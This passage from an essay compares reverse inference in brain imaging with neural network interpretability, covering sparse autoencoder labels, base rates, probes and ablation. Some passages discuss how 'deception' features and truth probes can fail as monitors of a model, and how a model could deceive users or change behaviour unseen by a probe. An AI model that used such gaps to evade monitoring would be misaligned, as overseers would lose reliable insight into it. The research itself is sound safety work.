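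Transfer between less similar tasks can be much weaker. Knops and colleagues trained a decoder to distinguish left from right eye movements, with an accuracy of about 70%. They then applied it to activity in part of the parietal lobe while the same people did arithmetic, treating "right" as a prediction of addition and "left" as subtraction. The decoder was correct for 61% of additions and 49% of subtractions. Since it returned "right" for the other 51% of subtractions, a "right" output favours addition over subtraction by only 0.61/0.51, or about 1.2 to 1.

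Knops and colleagues concluded that the area contributes to both eye movements and arithmetic. Weiskopf objects that this brings back the original problem, because the same pattern now has at least two possible interpretations. It might indicate an eye movement, a step in a calculation or some more abstract operation common to both. A successful transfer can thus show that a pattern is less selective than it seemed for the process researchers trained the decoder on.

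The pain signature has had mixed results outside the original experiments. López-Solà, Pujol and colleagues (2022), in *The neurologic pain signature responds to nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory treatment vs placebo*, found that it responds to an anti-inflammatory drug in people with knee arthritis. This is encouraging because Wager and colleagues had developed the signature by applying heat to the forearms of healthy people, and had warned that patients or other kinds of pain might require different signatures.

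*A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain* reports that existing pain signatures could not predict how strongly people showed pain in their faces, so the researchers trained a separate decoder. Its pattern overlapped little or not at all with the earlier ones. *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation* describes the original signature as a marker of only one component of pain. Someone who infers "pain" from that signature should therefore specify which component they mean, since a person's ratings, facial expression and brain activity may not change together.

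Training a decoder on many experiments may help it work on new ones. Menuet, Meudec and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images*, trained neural networks on tens of thousands of brain images and tested them on studies left out of training. The labels were mental concepts that psychologists use to describe what a task requires, rather than task names. A decoder that predicts a concept across very different studies is less likely to depend on the buttons or pictures used in one experiment.

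The labels came from the images' descriptions, so they can contain researchers' mistaken assumptions, as the words in Neurosynth can. Testing the decoder on unseen studies would not reveal such a mistake if those studies used the same task and description. A more demanding test would leave every study that used a particular task out of training and check the decoder's predictions against behaviour.

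## Naming what a neural network component responds to

A decoder starts with known tasks and learns which brain activity goes with them. Researchers who study artificial neural networks often work in the opposite direction. They choose one component, look at the inputs that activate it most, and label it accordingly, for instance as a component for days of the week. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) argues that this field is running into problems neuroscientists have already met, and cites Poldrack's 2006 article as an example.

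Neural networks are much easier to study than brains because researchers can record every activation exactly, repeat an input and get the same result, and test a component on millions of inputs. Networks therefore help show which difficulties with reverse inference come from a shortage of data and which would remain no matter how much data researchers had.

### Neurons and features

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its simplest component is a neuron, which outputs one number, called its activation, for each token. Researchers say the neuron "fires" when its activation exceeds zero or some other threshold.

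Many neurons fire on several unrelated kinds of text, which makes them hard to label. Researchers therefore often train a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder. It takes the list of numbers that a layer of the model produces for a token, x, and rewrites it approximately as a sum:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + b

Each d is a fixed list of numbers, as long as x, that the autoencoder has learned. Each f is the activation of one "feature" on this token, and b is a constant. Training pushes most of the activations to zero, and researchers hope that each remaining feature will correspond to something a person can recognise. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026), for example, applies autoencoders to Google's Gemma 3 models. Each autoencoder has 16,384 features, of which only about 10 to 20 are active on a given token.

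Neurons are parts of the model, while features are approximations that the autoencoder has learned. If a feature fails to fire on a relevant input, the cause may be the autoencoder rather than the model.

### How a component gets its label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the labelling. They had GPT-4 write explanations for about 300,000 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. Later researchers have mostly followed the same steps:

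1. They run a large body of text through the network and record where the component fires.
2. They collect the excerpts with the strongest activations, often with some weaker ones.
3. A language model reads these excerpts and writes a short description of what they have in common.
4. A language model uses the description to predict where the component will fire in new excerpts, and the researchers score the label by how well the predictions match.

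Bills and colleagues scored each explanation by the correlation between predicted and actual activations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes a pipeline for sparse autoencoders and adds five scoring methods that need less computation or are more varied. In one of them, the researchers mark certain tokens in an excerpt and ask a model whether the component activated on them.

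Newer pipelines rely less on the strongest activations. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes it as typical to choose excerpts from across a feature's whole range of activation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten of the excerpts with the strongest activations and five from each quarter of the range.

Researchers have no verified labels to compare these with, so each label is a hypothesis that they can judge only by its predictions. *DECODE* (2026), which presents a tool for finding faulty labels, notes that different language models often write contradictory explanations of the same feature.

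### Function and current activity

Researchers draw two kinds of conclusions from a component's activations. They may infer the component's function from its activations on many inputs, and conclude, for example, that a feature detects threats. Or they may infer what the network is doing at a given moment from the component's activation on one input, and conclude that the network is processing a threat. Only the second is reverse inference in Poldrack's sense. The first is closer to the inference that Pauli and colleagues drew about parts of the striatum.

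The two are easy to confuse because the same label is used for both. Karne gives the example of an auditor who reads that a feature is labelled "deception" and then uses the feature to monitor a model. The auditor needs the label to be right, but also needs to know how probable deception is when the feature fires and how often deception occurs without the feature firing, neither of which can be learned from even a good label.

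### What the top activations leave out

When researchers examine the inputs that activate a component, they learn what share of them contain a given concept. This share is the posterior, P(concept | ACT), and the prior is the concept's frequency in the text they used. Among inputs that contain the concept, the share that activate the component is a likelihood, P(ACT | concept), which researchers call the component's sensitivity.

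Suppose a body of text mentions watermelons 1,000 times. One feature fires on 900 of the mentions, another fires on 50, and neither fires on anything else. Every activating excerpt for both features is about watermelons, so both will get the same label. A researcher can discover that the second feature misses 95% of the mentions only by collecting mentions whether or not the feature fired on them.

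A feature's strongest activations are not enough to determine the posterior, which is the probability that an input contains a concept given that the feature is active. The ten excerpts that activate a feature most strongly might all mention watermelons, while most of its weaker activations come from sentences about red cars.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the problem using a neuron that fires only on pets. When tested on six pictures, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, the neuron fires on the dogs and the cat.

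| Label | Share of activating pictures that fit the label | Share of fitting pictures that activate the neuron | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The overlap is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one. Suppose a neuron activates for every picture of a pet and no others. The activating pictures alone cannot distinguish "pet" from "animal", because they all fit both labels, and the pictures that fit each label cannot distinguish "pet" from "dog", because they all activate the neuron. The overlap identifies the right label because it uses both kinds of evidence.

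Engineers usually call a detector's posterior "precision" and its sensitivity "recall". Oikarinen and colleagues swap the terms because they treat the label as a prediction of when the neuron will fire. Here "precision" always means the posterior.

### Base rates and look-alikes

Suppose a feature fires on 90% of the tokens in threats of violence and on 1% of all other tokens. The Bayes factor is 90, far above the 10 that Jeffreys required for strong evidence. In a million tokens of text, the feature would behave as follows:

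| | Threats are 1 token in 1,000 | Threats are 1 token in 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in threats | 1,000 | 200,000 |
| Of these, tokens that activate the feature | 900 | 180,000 |
| Other tokens | 999,000 | 800,000 |
| Of these, tokens that activate the feature | 9,990 | 8,000 |
| Posterior | 0.08 | 0.96 |

The feature is the same in both columns, but more than nine in ten of its activations are false alarms in ordinary text, while nearly all are correct in a collection of threatening letters. To reach a posterior of 0.9 in ordinary text, the feature would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 10,000.

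Yarkoni also disagreed with Lieberman and Eisenberger about base rates, but for a neural network feature, researchers can measure them. Anyone who plans to use the feature on a certain kind of text can count the threats in a sample of that text.

The feature might also fire on 60% of the tokens in sports reports where one team "destroys" or "murders" another. Activation would then favour a threat over sporting language by only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5 to 1. This is consistent with the Bayes factor of 90. If violent sporting language makes up 1% of the tokens outside threats, it contributes 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006 to the overall false-alarm rate of 0.01, or 60% of all false alarms.

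Machery's defence works better here than in brain imaging, because researchers can measure both likelihoods by collecting examples. With 1,000 tokens from threats and 1,000 from sports reports, chosen independently, the ratio of 1.5 has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4 to 1.6. Researchers can also construct a rival. If they suspect that a feature depends on violent verbs, they can write harmless sentences that contain them. Some tests of labels now include such rivals. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* adds "harder negatives", excerpts where the feature is inactive but a similar feature fires. A label that is too broad might pass a test on random excerpts, but it will often wrongly fit these.

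As in brain imaging, researchers can still overlook a rival explanation for a component's response. Someone who compared its responses to threats only with its responses to recipes might never learn that it also responds to sports reports.

Hutzler's defence is also stronger for neural networks, because data are plentiful. If each column in the earlier word-task example had 10,000 independent inputs, the interval for the Bayes factor of 6 would run from 5.6 to 6.4, instead of from 1.5 to 23. A researcher who wants to know what an activation means in customer-service chats can measure the rates in those chats.

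The feature will not always perform this well. Suppose that violent sporting language makes up 20% of the harmless tokens on a football forum, and the feature fires on the rest at the same rate as before. The false-alarm rate then rises to about 12%, and the Bayes factor falls from 90 to about 7. Researchers therefore have to measure these rates again whenever they use the feature on a different kind of text.

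### How well labels match activations

The first large check of automated labels found many errors. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8 with Bills and colleagues' method. They used a language model to list words and phrases that fitted each explanation, put these into sentences, and recorded whether the neuron activated. They also searched a large body of text for phrases that did activate the neuron, and used the language model to check whether these fitted the explanation.

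On average, 64% of the phrases that fitted a neuron's explanation activated the neuron, and 50% of the phrases that activated it fitted the explanation. A neuron explained as responding to days of the week fired on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and one explained as responding to colours fired on "violet" but not "magenta". Across these 300 neurons, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with Huang and colleagues' combined measure of accuracy, so a higher score did not indicate a more accurate explanation.

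Huang and colleagues describe how a poor explanation can get a high score. Bills and colleagues calculated the score from ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. If a neuron fires only on "2000" but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001", the error shows up only if one of the excerpts contains "2001". If "2001" appears in one excerpt in 1,000, the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts contains it is about 0.5%.

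Oikarinen and colleagues later confirmed that this way of sampling is a weakness. They made correct labels too broad by adding as many wrong inputs as there were right ones. The ordinary correlation correctly fell in more than 99% of cases, but when they calculated it from a mixture of top and random inputs, it fell in only 60%. Of the 18 measures they tested, only five reliably penalised both labels that were too broad and those that were too narrow.

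An activation could be extremely strong evidence for a concept by Poldrack's measure even if inferring the concept from it is wrong 50% of the time. If a typical concept accounted for one token in 1,000 of the text that Huang and colleagues searched, a posterior of 0.5 would mean that activation had raised the odds from 1:999 to 1:1, a Bayes factor of 999. But their finding still counts heavily against inferring a neuron's function, because a neuron that fires on "Wednesday" and not on "Thursday" does not detect weekdays.

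Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how reliably sparse autoencoder features fire. They created their tests without using labels, to separate a feature's faults from those of its label. They gave a language model 15 excerpts that activated a feature and had it write ten similar texts. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of these new texts on which it fired.

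In an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested features had labels that scored at least 0.9. Most of these fired on more than half of the new texts, but 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. To check that the texts were fair, people compared some that had failed to activate a feature with the original excerpts. They judged 79% of these texts indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of texts that had activated the feature.

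Larger autoencoders had less sensitive features. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in autoencoders with about 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with about a million. One known cause of low sensitivity is that a specific feature can fire in place of a general one. A feature for mathematics may stay inactive on a passage about algebra because a feature for algebra fires instead, so the autoencoder activates one feature rather than two.

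These averages probably make the features look better than they are, because Tian and colleagues left out any feature that fired too rarely or that stopped firing when they shortened its excerpts. This removed 79% of the features in the largest autoencoders. The averages are still far higher than the figures from brain imaging, where only 19% of language experiments activated Poldrack's cube. The difference between 0.93 and 0.86 would hardly change a Bayes factor, and Tian and colleagues did not measure false-alarm rates.

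Labels add errors of their own. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a model to write better explanations, describes a feature that a public directory had labelled "web development instructions". When the researchers had a model write texts to fit that label, none of them activated the feature, which actually responds to the programming language Dart. Another feature was labelled "third-person singular verbs", although it responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. Both labels fit the excerpts that activate the features, since Dart is a tool for web development and "hates" is a third-person verb, but they are too broad, because nearly everything else that fits them leaves the features inactive.

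Oikarinen and colleagues point out that tests with invented texts favour labels that are too narrow, because texts written to fit a description cover only part of what it includes. A model asked for sentences about web development, for example, may never write about Dart. The measured sensitivity of a component that responds only to Dart would then be zero, when the true figure is only very low.

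### Labels that depend on the dataset

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google (2021) found that the same neuron in BERT, an early language model, could seem to mean quite different things depending on the source of the text. They ran 624,712 sentences from four sources through the model and examined the ten that most activated each neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels were about characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

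Neuron 221 was not unusual. The researchers annotated the top sentences of 25 neurons, mixed with random selections of sentences, without knowing which sets were which. They found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four sources.

They also looked at random directions, which are arbitrary weighted sums of all the neurons in the layer. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, 82% of the sets from random directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences. By the law of likelihood, a pattern in the top ten sentences is therefore no evidence that a neuron is a more meaningful unit than a random direction.

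Bolukbasi and colleagues think the main cause is how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences get similar activations across the whole layer, so the sentences that score highest in any direction tend to be neighbours and share a topic. Sentences from each source also occupy their own region, so the highest-scoring sentences in one source have little to do with those in another. Annotators may also have imagined some of the patterns.

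*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggests two ways to reduce the illusion. One is to study neurons that raise the probability of a particular next word, which should behave more consistently. The other is to use varied text, so that a pattern has to hold across several kinds of writing. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text.

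This result supports Hutzler's view that probabilities should be relative to a task. Neuron 221 may be associated with songs in Quora questions and with dates in Wikipedia, much as Klein's piston does different things in different contexts. But the ten Quora sentences that activate the neuron most strongly do not give the likelihoods even for Quora. And a researcher who has used only one source has no reason to suspect that the label applies only to that source.

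Modern features are more stable, but their labels can still fail on unfamiliar text. Karne tested this with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A computer can convert one into the other without changing a word. Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, and selected features that fired on both the English original of a sentence and a Russian paraphrase. These features seemed to follow meaning, and their labels, such as "political leaders" or "diseases and conditions", also described meaning.

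Karne then counted how often each feature failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence. The figures come from an early layer and a late layer of Gemma 3 27B:

| Version of the sentence | Misses at layer 16 | Misses at layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

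The gap between the two alphabets at layer 53 cannot come from meaning, because the sentences are identical apart from their letters. Karne suggests that features work best on the forms of text that were most common in training. The comparison between English and Serbian is harder to interpret, because Karne selected features that had already fired on the English and Russian versions, which biased the test towards those languages. A related feature may also have fired on the Serbian sentences in place of the one that failed.

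Misses matter much more when someone reasons from a feature's inactivity than when they reason from its activation. Suppose a feature has a false-alarm rate of 1% in every language and the miss rates for layer 53. An activation then favours the concept by 93 to 1 in English and 65 to 1 in Serbian Cyrillic, which makes little practical difference. If the feature does not activate, the odds of the concept fall by a factor of 14 in English but only 3 in Serbian Cyrillic. An auditor who treats inactivity as a sign of safety would be considerably overconfident about Serbian, and the label would not indicate the problem.

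### From the content of an input to a process

All of these measurements concern what an input contains, but people most want to know what the network is doing. Anyone can tell whether a text mentions deception by reading it, so a feature would be far more valuable if its activation showed that the model was deceiving someone. Counting texts that mention deception does not establish this.

Hutzler's example of the mental lexicon has the same gap, since seeing words on a screen does not prove that a person looked them up in memory. In a network, likelihoods for content are easy to measure because people can read the inputs and sort them by content, but they cannot sort inputs by process just by reading them.

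*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines a popular way of looking for reasoning processes. Researchers compare texts in which a model or a person works through a problem step by step with ordinary texts, and treat the features that are more active on the worked solutions as "reasoning features". But worked solutions also contain characteristic words such as "wait", "but" and "let", so the comparison has the same weakness as pure insertion in brain imaging.

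Ma and colleagues applied this method to six models and took the 100 best candidates in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and source of reasoning texts. For each candidate, they found the words that activated it most and inserted a few of them into ordinary web text. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the candidates became more active by at least 0.2 standard deviations. In the three models they studied most closely, activity rose by at least 0.8 standard deviations, which counts as a large effect, in 23% to 66% of the candidates.

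These percentages somewhat favour the critics, because Ma and colleagues tried several ways of inserting the words and counted the one with the strongest effect. For 248 of the candidates that the words did not affect, they used a language model to search for exceptions. The model wrote texts that contained no reasoning but activated the feature, and reworded reasoning texts until they no longer activated it. It found enough exceptions that none of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to stock phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

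Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose that a cue such as "wait" always adds 1 to the same direction in the layer, while the reasoning itself has the same total strength but varies from text to text and spreads over 100 other directions, with about 0.1 in each. A common kind of sparse autoencoder subtracts a fixed amount from every activation and replaces any negative result with zero. If that amount is 0.2, the cue keeps 0.8, but nearly all of the small values become zero. Measured by the sum of squares, 64% of the cue remains, compared with about 1% of the reasoning. The autoencoder therefore tends to learn the cue even when the reasoning is present in the layer. The model is deliberately simple and does not prove that real autoencoders behave this way.

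The exceptions found by the search are strong evidence against the inference to a function. A feature that fires on "Let's break down" in a text without reasoning, and stops firing when someone rewords a proof, does not detect reasoning. The exceptions are weaker evidence against reverse inference, because a determined search can find exceptions to almost any rule without showing how common they are. If people seldom write "Let's break down" except when they reason, the phrase and the feature are both good evidence of reasoning in ordinary text. In Weiskopf's terms, the feature could support a predictive inference but not a functional one. The prediction would fail once the phrase no longer reliably accompanied reasoning, for instance if a model learned to write in the style of a proof without working anything out.

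Another experiment shows that a label can score well without reflecting anything the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia family of language models and on copies whose internal weights they replaced with random numbers. The random copies could not produce sensible text. Yet in many cases, especially among the larger models, the labels of their features scored nearly as well as those from trained models.

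The likely reason is that a random network still passes on information about which word it has received. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks fired mostly on one word or a few, while features in the later layers of trained networks became less tied to single words. A label such as "the word 'serendipitous'" can be accurate for a feature from either type of network. Scores for labels therefore measure how predictable a feature is, and researchers need a separate comparison with a random network to learn whether training contributed to that predictability.

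Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Researchers who label features, like those who use decoders, still have to find out whether the rest of the network uses the information and what the component does with it. They can investigate both by removing or amplifying a feature and watching the model's behaviour.

Machery's comparison of rival explanations is difficult to apply when the rivals are processes. Suppose a feature labelled "deception" activates while a model answers a question about a bank. The model might be misleading the user, or it might only be discussing fraud. To compare these explanations, a researcher needs the likelihood of activation under each. The likelihood for discussing fraud is easy to measure because honest discussions of fraud are easy to collect. Measuring the likelihood for misleading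 the user requires cases in which the researcher already knows that the model is misleading someone. A false answer is not enough, since the model may be mistaken. The researcher has to create a situation in which the model demonstrably has the right answer but gives a different one, and then assume that the same internal process occurs when the model deceives people elsewhere.

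## Probes and interventions in neural networks

Researchers can also use a whole layer of a neural network as evidence, instead of one component at a time. They train a probe, a classifier that predicts a property from the network's internal activations. Probes are the counterpart of brain decoders, and the argument for both is that many activations together may be better evidence than any one of them. Researchers can also change any activation in a network and see whether the network behaves differently, an experiment that is rarely possible with brains.

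### How a linear probe works

To train a probe for verbs, researchers run sentences through a trained network, record the numbers that one layer outputs for each word (its activations), and label each word as a verb or not. As with a linear decoder, a program then finds a weight for each activation, and researchers test whether the weighted sum identifies verbs in new sentences. The network's own weights don't change. With more than two labels, the probe calculates a sum for each label and picks the label with the highest sum.

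One objection to brain decoders, that neurons do not receive signals from voxels, is much weaker for neural network probes. A probe works on the same numbers that the next part of the network receives, and that part also calculates weighted sums. If a linear probe can pick out verbs, a neuron in the next layer could usually do so too, but the probe's success does not show that any neuron does.

### Control tasks

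A probe may be accurate because it has learned the task itself, with little help from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, checked for this using ELMo, an early language model. Their probes gave each word one of 45 grammatical tags, such as singular noun. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag.

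| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on real answers and on random ones its "selectivity", which is unrelated to the selectivity of a brain region. The large nonlinear probe could memorise nearly anything, so its 97.3% accuracy is poor evidence about how ELMo represents grammar. On a harder task, finding which word in a sentence each word depends on, a probe of this kind was slightly more accurate with random answers (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%).

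The control task can also change which layer seems to represent grammar better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but the gap between its accuracy on the grammar task and on the control task was larger on the second layer (31.4 points versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise.

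*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task does not resemble language. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but its random tag never changes, so the best strategy is simply to memorise each word's tag. The control therefore measures one way a probe can be accurate without much help from the network, and there may be others. The control task is still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, recommends distrusting a probe that does nearly as well on it as on the real task.

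### Properties the network does not need

Even a probe that passes this check may detect something irrelevant to the network's task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Some networks saw only sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help them. Others saw the same number of sentences in various tenses. The researchers then trained probes to recognise tense from each network's activations.

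Across four network designs, the probes were 78% to 83% accurate for networks that could not use tense, and 80% to 83% accurate for the others. Chance was 50%. The team repeated the experiment, probing for whether subjects and objects were singular or plural. In all 12 comparisons, making a property useless lowered the probe's accuracy by at most 2.6 percentage points.

Much of the information came from the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word when it enters the network, which Ravichander and colleagues had taken from an earlier model. When they started with random embeddings instead, the probes' accuracy for tense fell to between 61% and 64%, but it was still about the same whether or not tense could help with the task. In a simpler experiment, networks judged whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter "c" at random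 into half of the strings, and probes could tell which strings contained it with accuracy well above chance.

These results revive the selectivity objection. If we treat a successful probe as evidence that a network uses a property, the false-alarm rate is the probability that the probe succeeds when the network does not need the property. In the tense experiment this rate was close to 1, because probes succeeded with all four designs. The probability of success when the network does use the property cannot exceed 1, so the Bayes factor, which is the ratio of this probability to the false-alarm rate, cannot be much above 1. In such cases, even a highly accurate probe provides almost no evidence that the network uses the property.

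### Removing a property

A more direct test is to remove the property and see whether the network does worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT:

1. They trained a linear probe to predict a property from BERT's last layer.
2. They removed from the activations every direction that the probe used.
3. They repeated this with new probes until none did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.
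4. They had BERT predict words from what remained.

Removing anything from a layer may cause damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly when it could see the word it was predicting.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
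|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad parts of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Starts of phrases | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Ends of phrases | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can read but the network does not use. Probes found the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common label, yet removing this information did no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use it in an earlier layer. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than random removal, which is good evidence that BERT uses it.

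Elazar and colleagues draw the same conclusion about grammatical relations, but the evidence for this is weak. BERT's last layer has only 768 numbers per word, so removing any 738 directions destroys almost all the information in it. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in its training, accuracy fell from 57% to 4.7% whether they removed the directions linked to grammatical relations or random ones.

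The paper also reports almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the importance of the property. With only six properties, a real correlation could easily be missed by chance. The individual cases are more convincing, especially the phrase boundaries.

### Patching, steering and recent results

Elazar and colleagues' method is a form of ablation, which means removing or disabling part of a network to see what changes. Two other interventions are common. In patching, researchers run the network on one input but replace some of its activations with those from another. For instance, if a network shown three objects answers "five" after receiving activations from a picture of five, those activations influence its answer. In steering, researchers add a multiple of a chosen direction to the activations:

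new activations = old activations + α × direction

A positive α strengthens whatever the direction represents, and a negative α weakens it.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) combined probes with patching in vision networks that count objects. In the last layer, probes accurately read the count from the activations corresponding to the objects, but patching these activations had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, patching the object activations changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. A failed probe therefore does not prove that activations are irrelevant, since they may carry an intermediate result that the network later turns into a count.

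Probes can also fail to locate the important part of a network because they are accurate at every layer. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes a probe that was perfectly accurate at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles text and images, whereas interventions pointed to layer 5.

In a safety-related example, *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder to examine a probe for truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The features most closely aligned with the probe overlapped by only about 12% with those most important to the model. Ablating features important to both changed up to 27% of the model's outputs. Ablating the same number of features important only to the probe disturbed the probe's readings but changed 6% of outputs, compared with 1% for random features.

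In Weiskopf's terms, such a probe can support a predictive reverse inference without supporting a functional one, because it can be accurate even if the model does not use the features the probe relies on. The pattern-based defence therefore also applies to neural networks when researchers only want to detect something.

But the two kinds of inference are not fully independent. If further training changed the features that drive a model's answers but not those that only the probe uses, the model would behave differently while the probe's readings stayed the same. A probe built on features that the model uses would be more likely to detect the change. Anyone who monitors a model with a probe therefore has a practical reason to care whether the model uses the features the probe reads, and should measure the probe's accuracy again after each round of training.

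### Features that change between training runs

Like the weights of a brain decoder, the features of a sparse autoencoder can change when researchers train it again. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, using the same text in the same order and varying only the random starting weights. GPT-2 did not change, so any difference between the features came from the autoencoders.

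Each feature has a direction in the layer. Gerasimov and colleagues counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. With more training, the share of these unstable features levelled off at around 8%.

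The unstable features were not just noise. As a group, they occupied much the same part of the layer in every run, which mathematicians would call a subspace. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose one autoencoder learns three perpendicular directions, d₁, d₂ and d₃, each of length 1, and another learns:

e₁ = (2d₁ + 2d₂ − d₃)/3

e₂ = (−d₁ + 2d₂ + 2d₃)/3

e₃ = (2d₁ − d₂ + 2d₃)/3

These are also perpendicular to each other and of length 1. None of them has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any of the first three, so by the 0.7 rule no feature has reappeared. Yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space.

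Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data whose true features they knew. They gave 80 features varied directions in 32 dimensions and confined another 20 to a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, while the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the explanation can work, but not that it accounts for every unstable feature in a real model.

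As with decoders, instability does little harm to prediction as long as researchers keep using the same autoencoder. But it weakens the claim that the network itself contains a component for the concept, because another autoencoder might divide the same subspace into features with different labels. That claim is more plausible for stable features. Disabling them also impaired GPT-2's predictions much more than disabling four times as many unstable features, a ratio chosen because unstable features fire less often.

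Stability also helps with Heap and colleagues' finding that labels can score well even for a network with random weights. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a randomised GPT-2, the labels again scored well but most of the stable features disappeared. A feature that keeps reappearing is therefore more likely to reflect something the network has learned. Testing whether the network uses it still requires an intervention.

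### Selectivity and importance

It would be convenient if the most selective components were also the most important. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this in networks that classify pictures. For each unit, they calculated:

selectivity = (mean activity for its preferred class − mean activity for the others) / (sum of the two means)

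A unit with a mean of 0.9 for dogs and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8. One that responds only to dogs scores 1, and one that responds equally to all classes scores 0. The researchers then disabled units one at a time and measured how much worse the network did.

Selective units were not especially important. In a network that recognised handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by disabling it was 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers. In a larger network trained on the ImageNet photographs, disabling selective units did no more harm than disabling others.

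The damage was averaged over all classes, which can hide a large effect on one of them. In a network with 1,000 classes, disabling a unit that cut accuracy on only one class, from 80% to 30%, would lower the average by just 0.05 percentage points. Studies of individual categories can find such effects. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, report that disabling units selective for particular categories caused separate recognition problems.

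Redundancy is another limitation, because disabling one unit may have no effect if other units do the same job. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) notes that an earlier study reached the same conclusion as Morcos and colleagues when it disabled single units, but found signs that selectivity was useful when it disabled many together.

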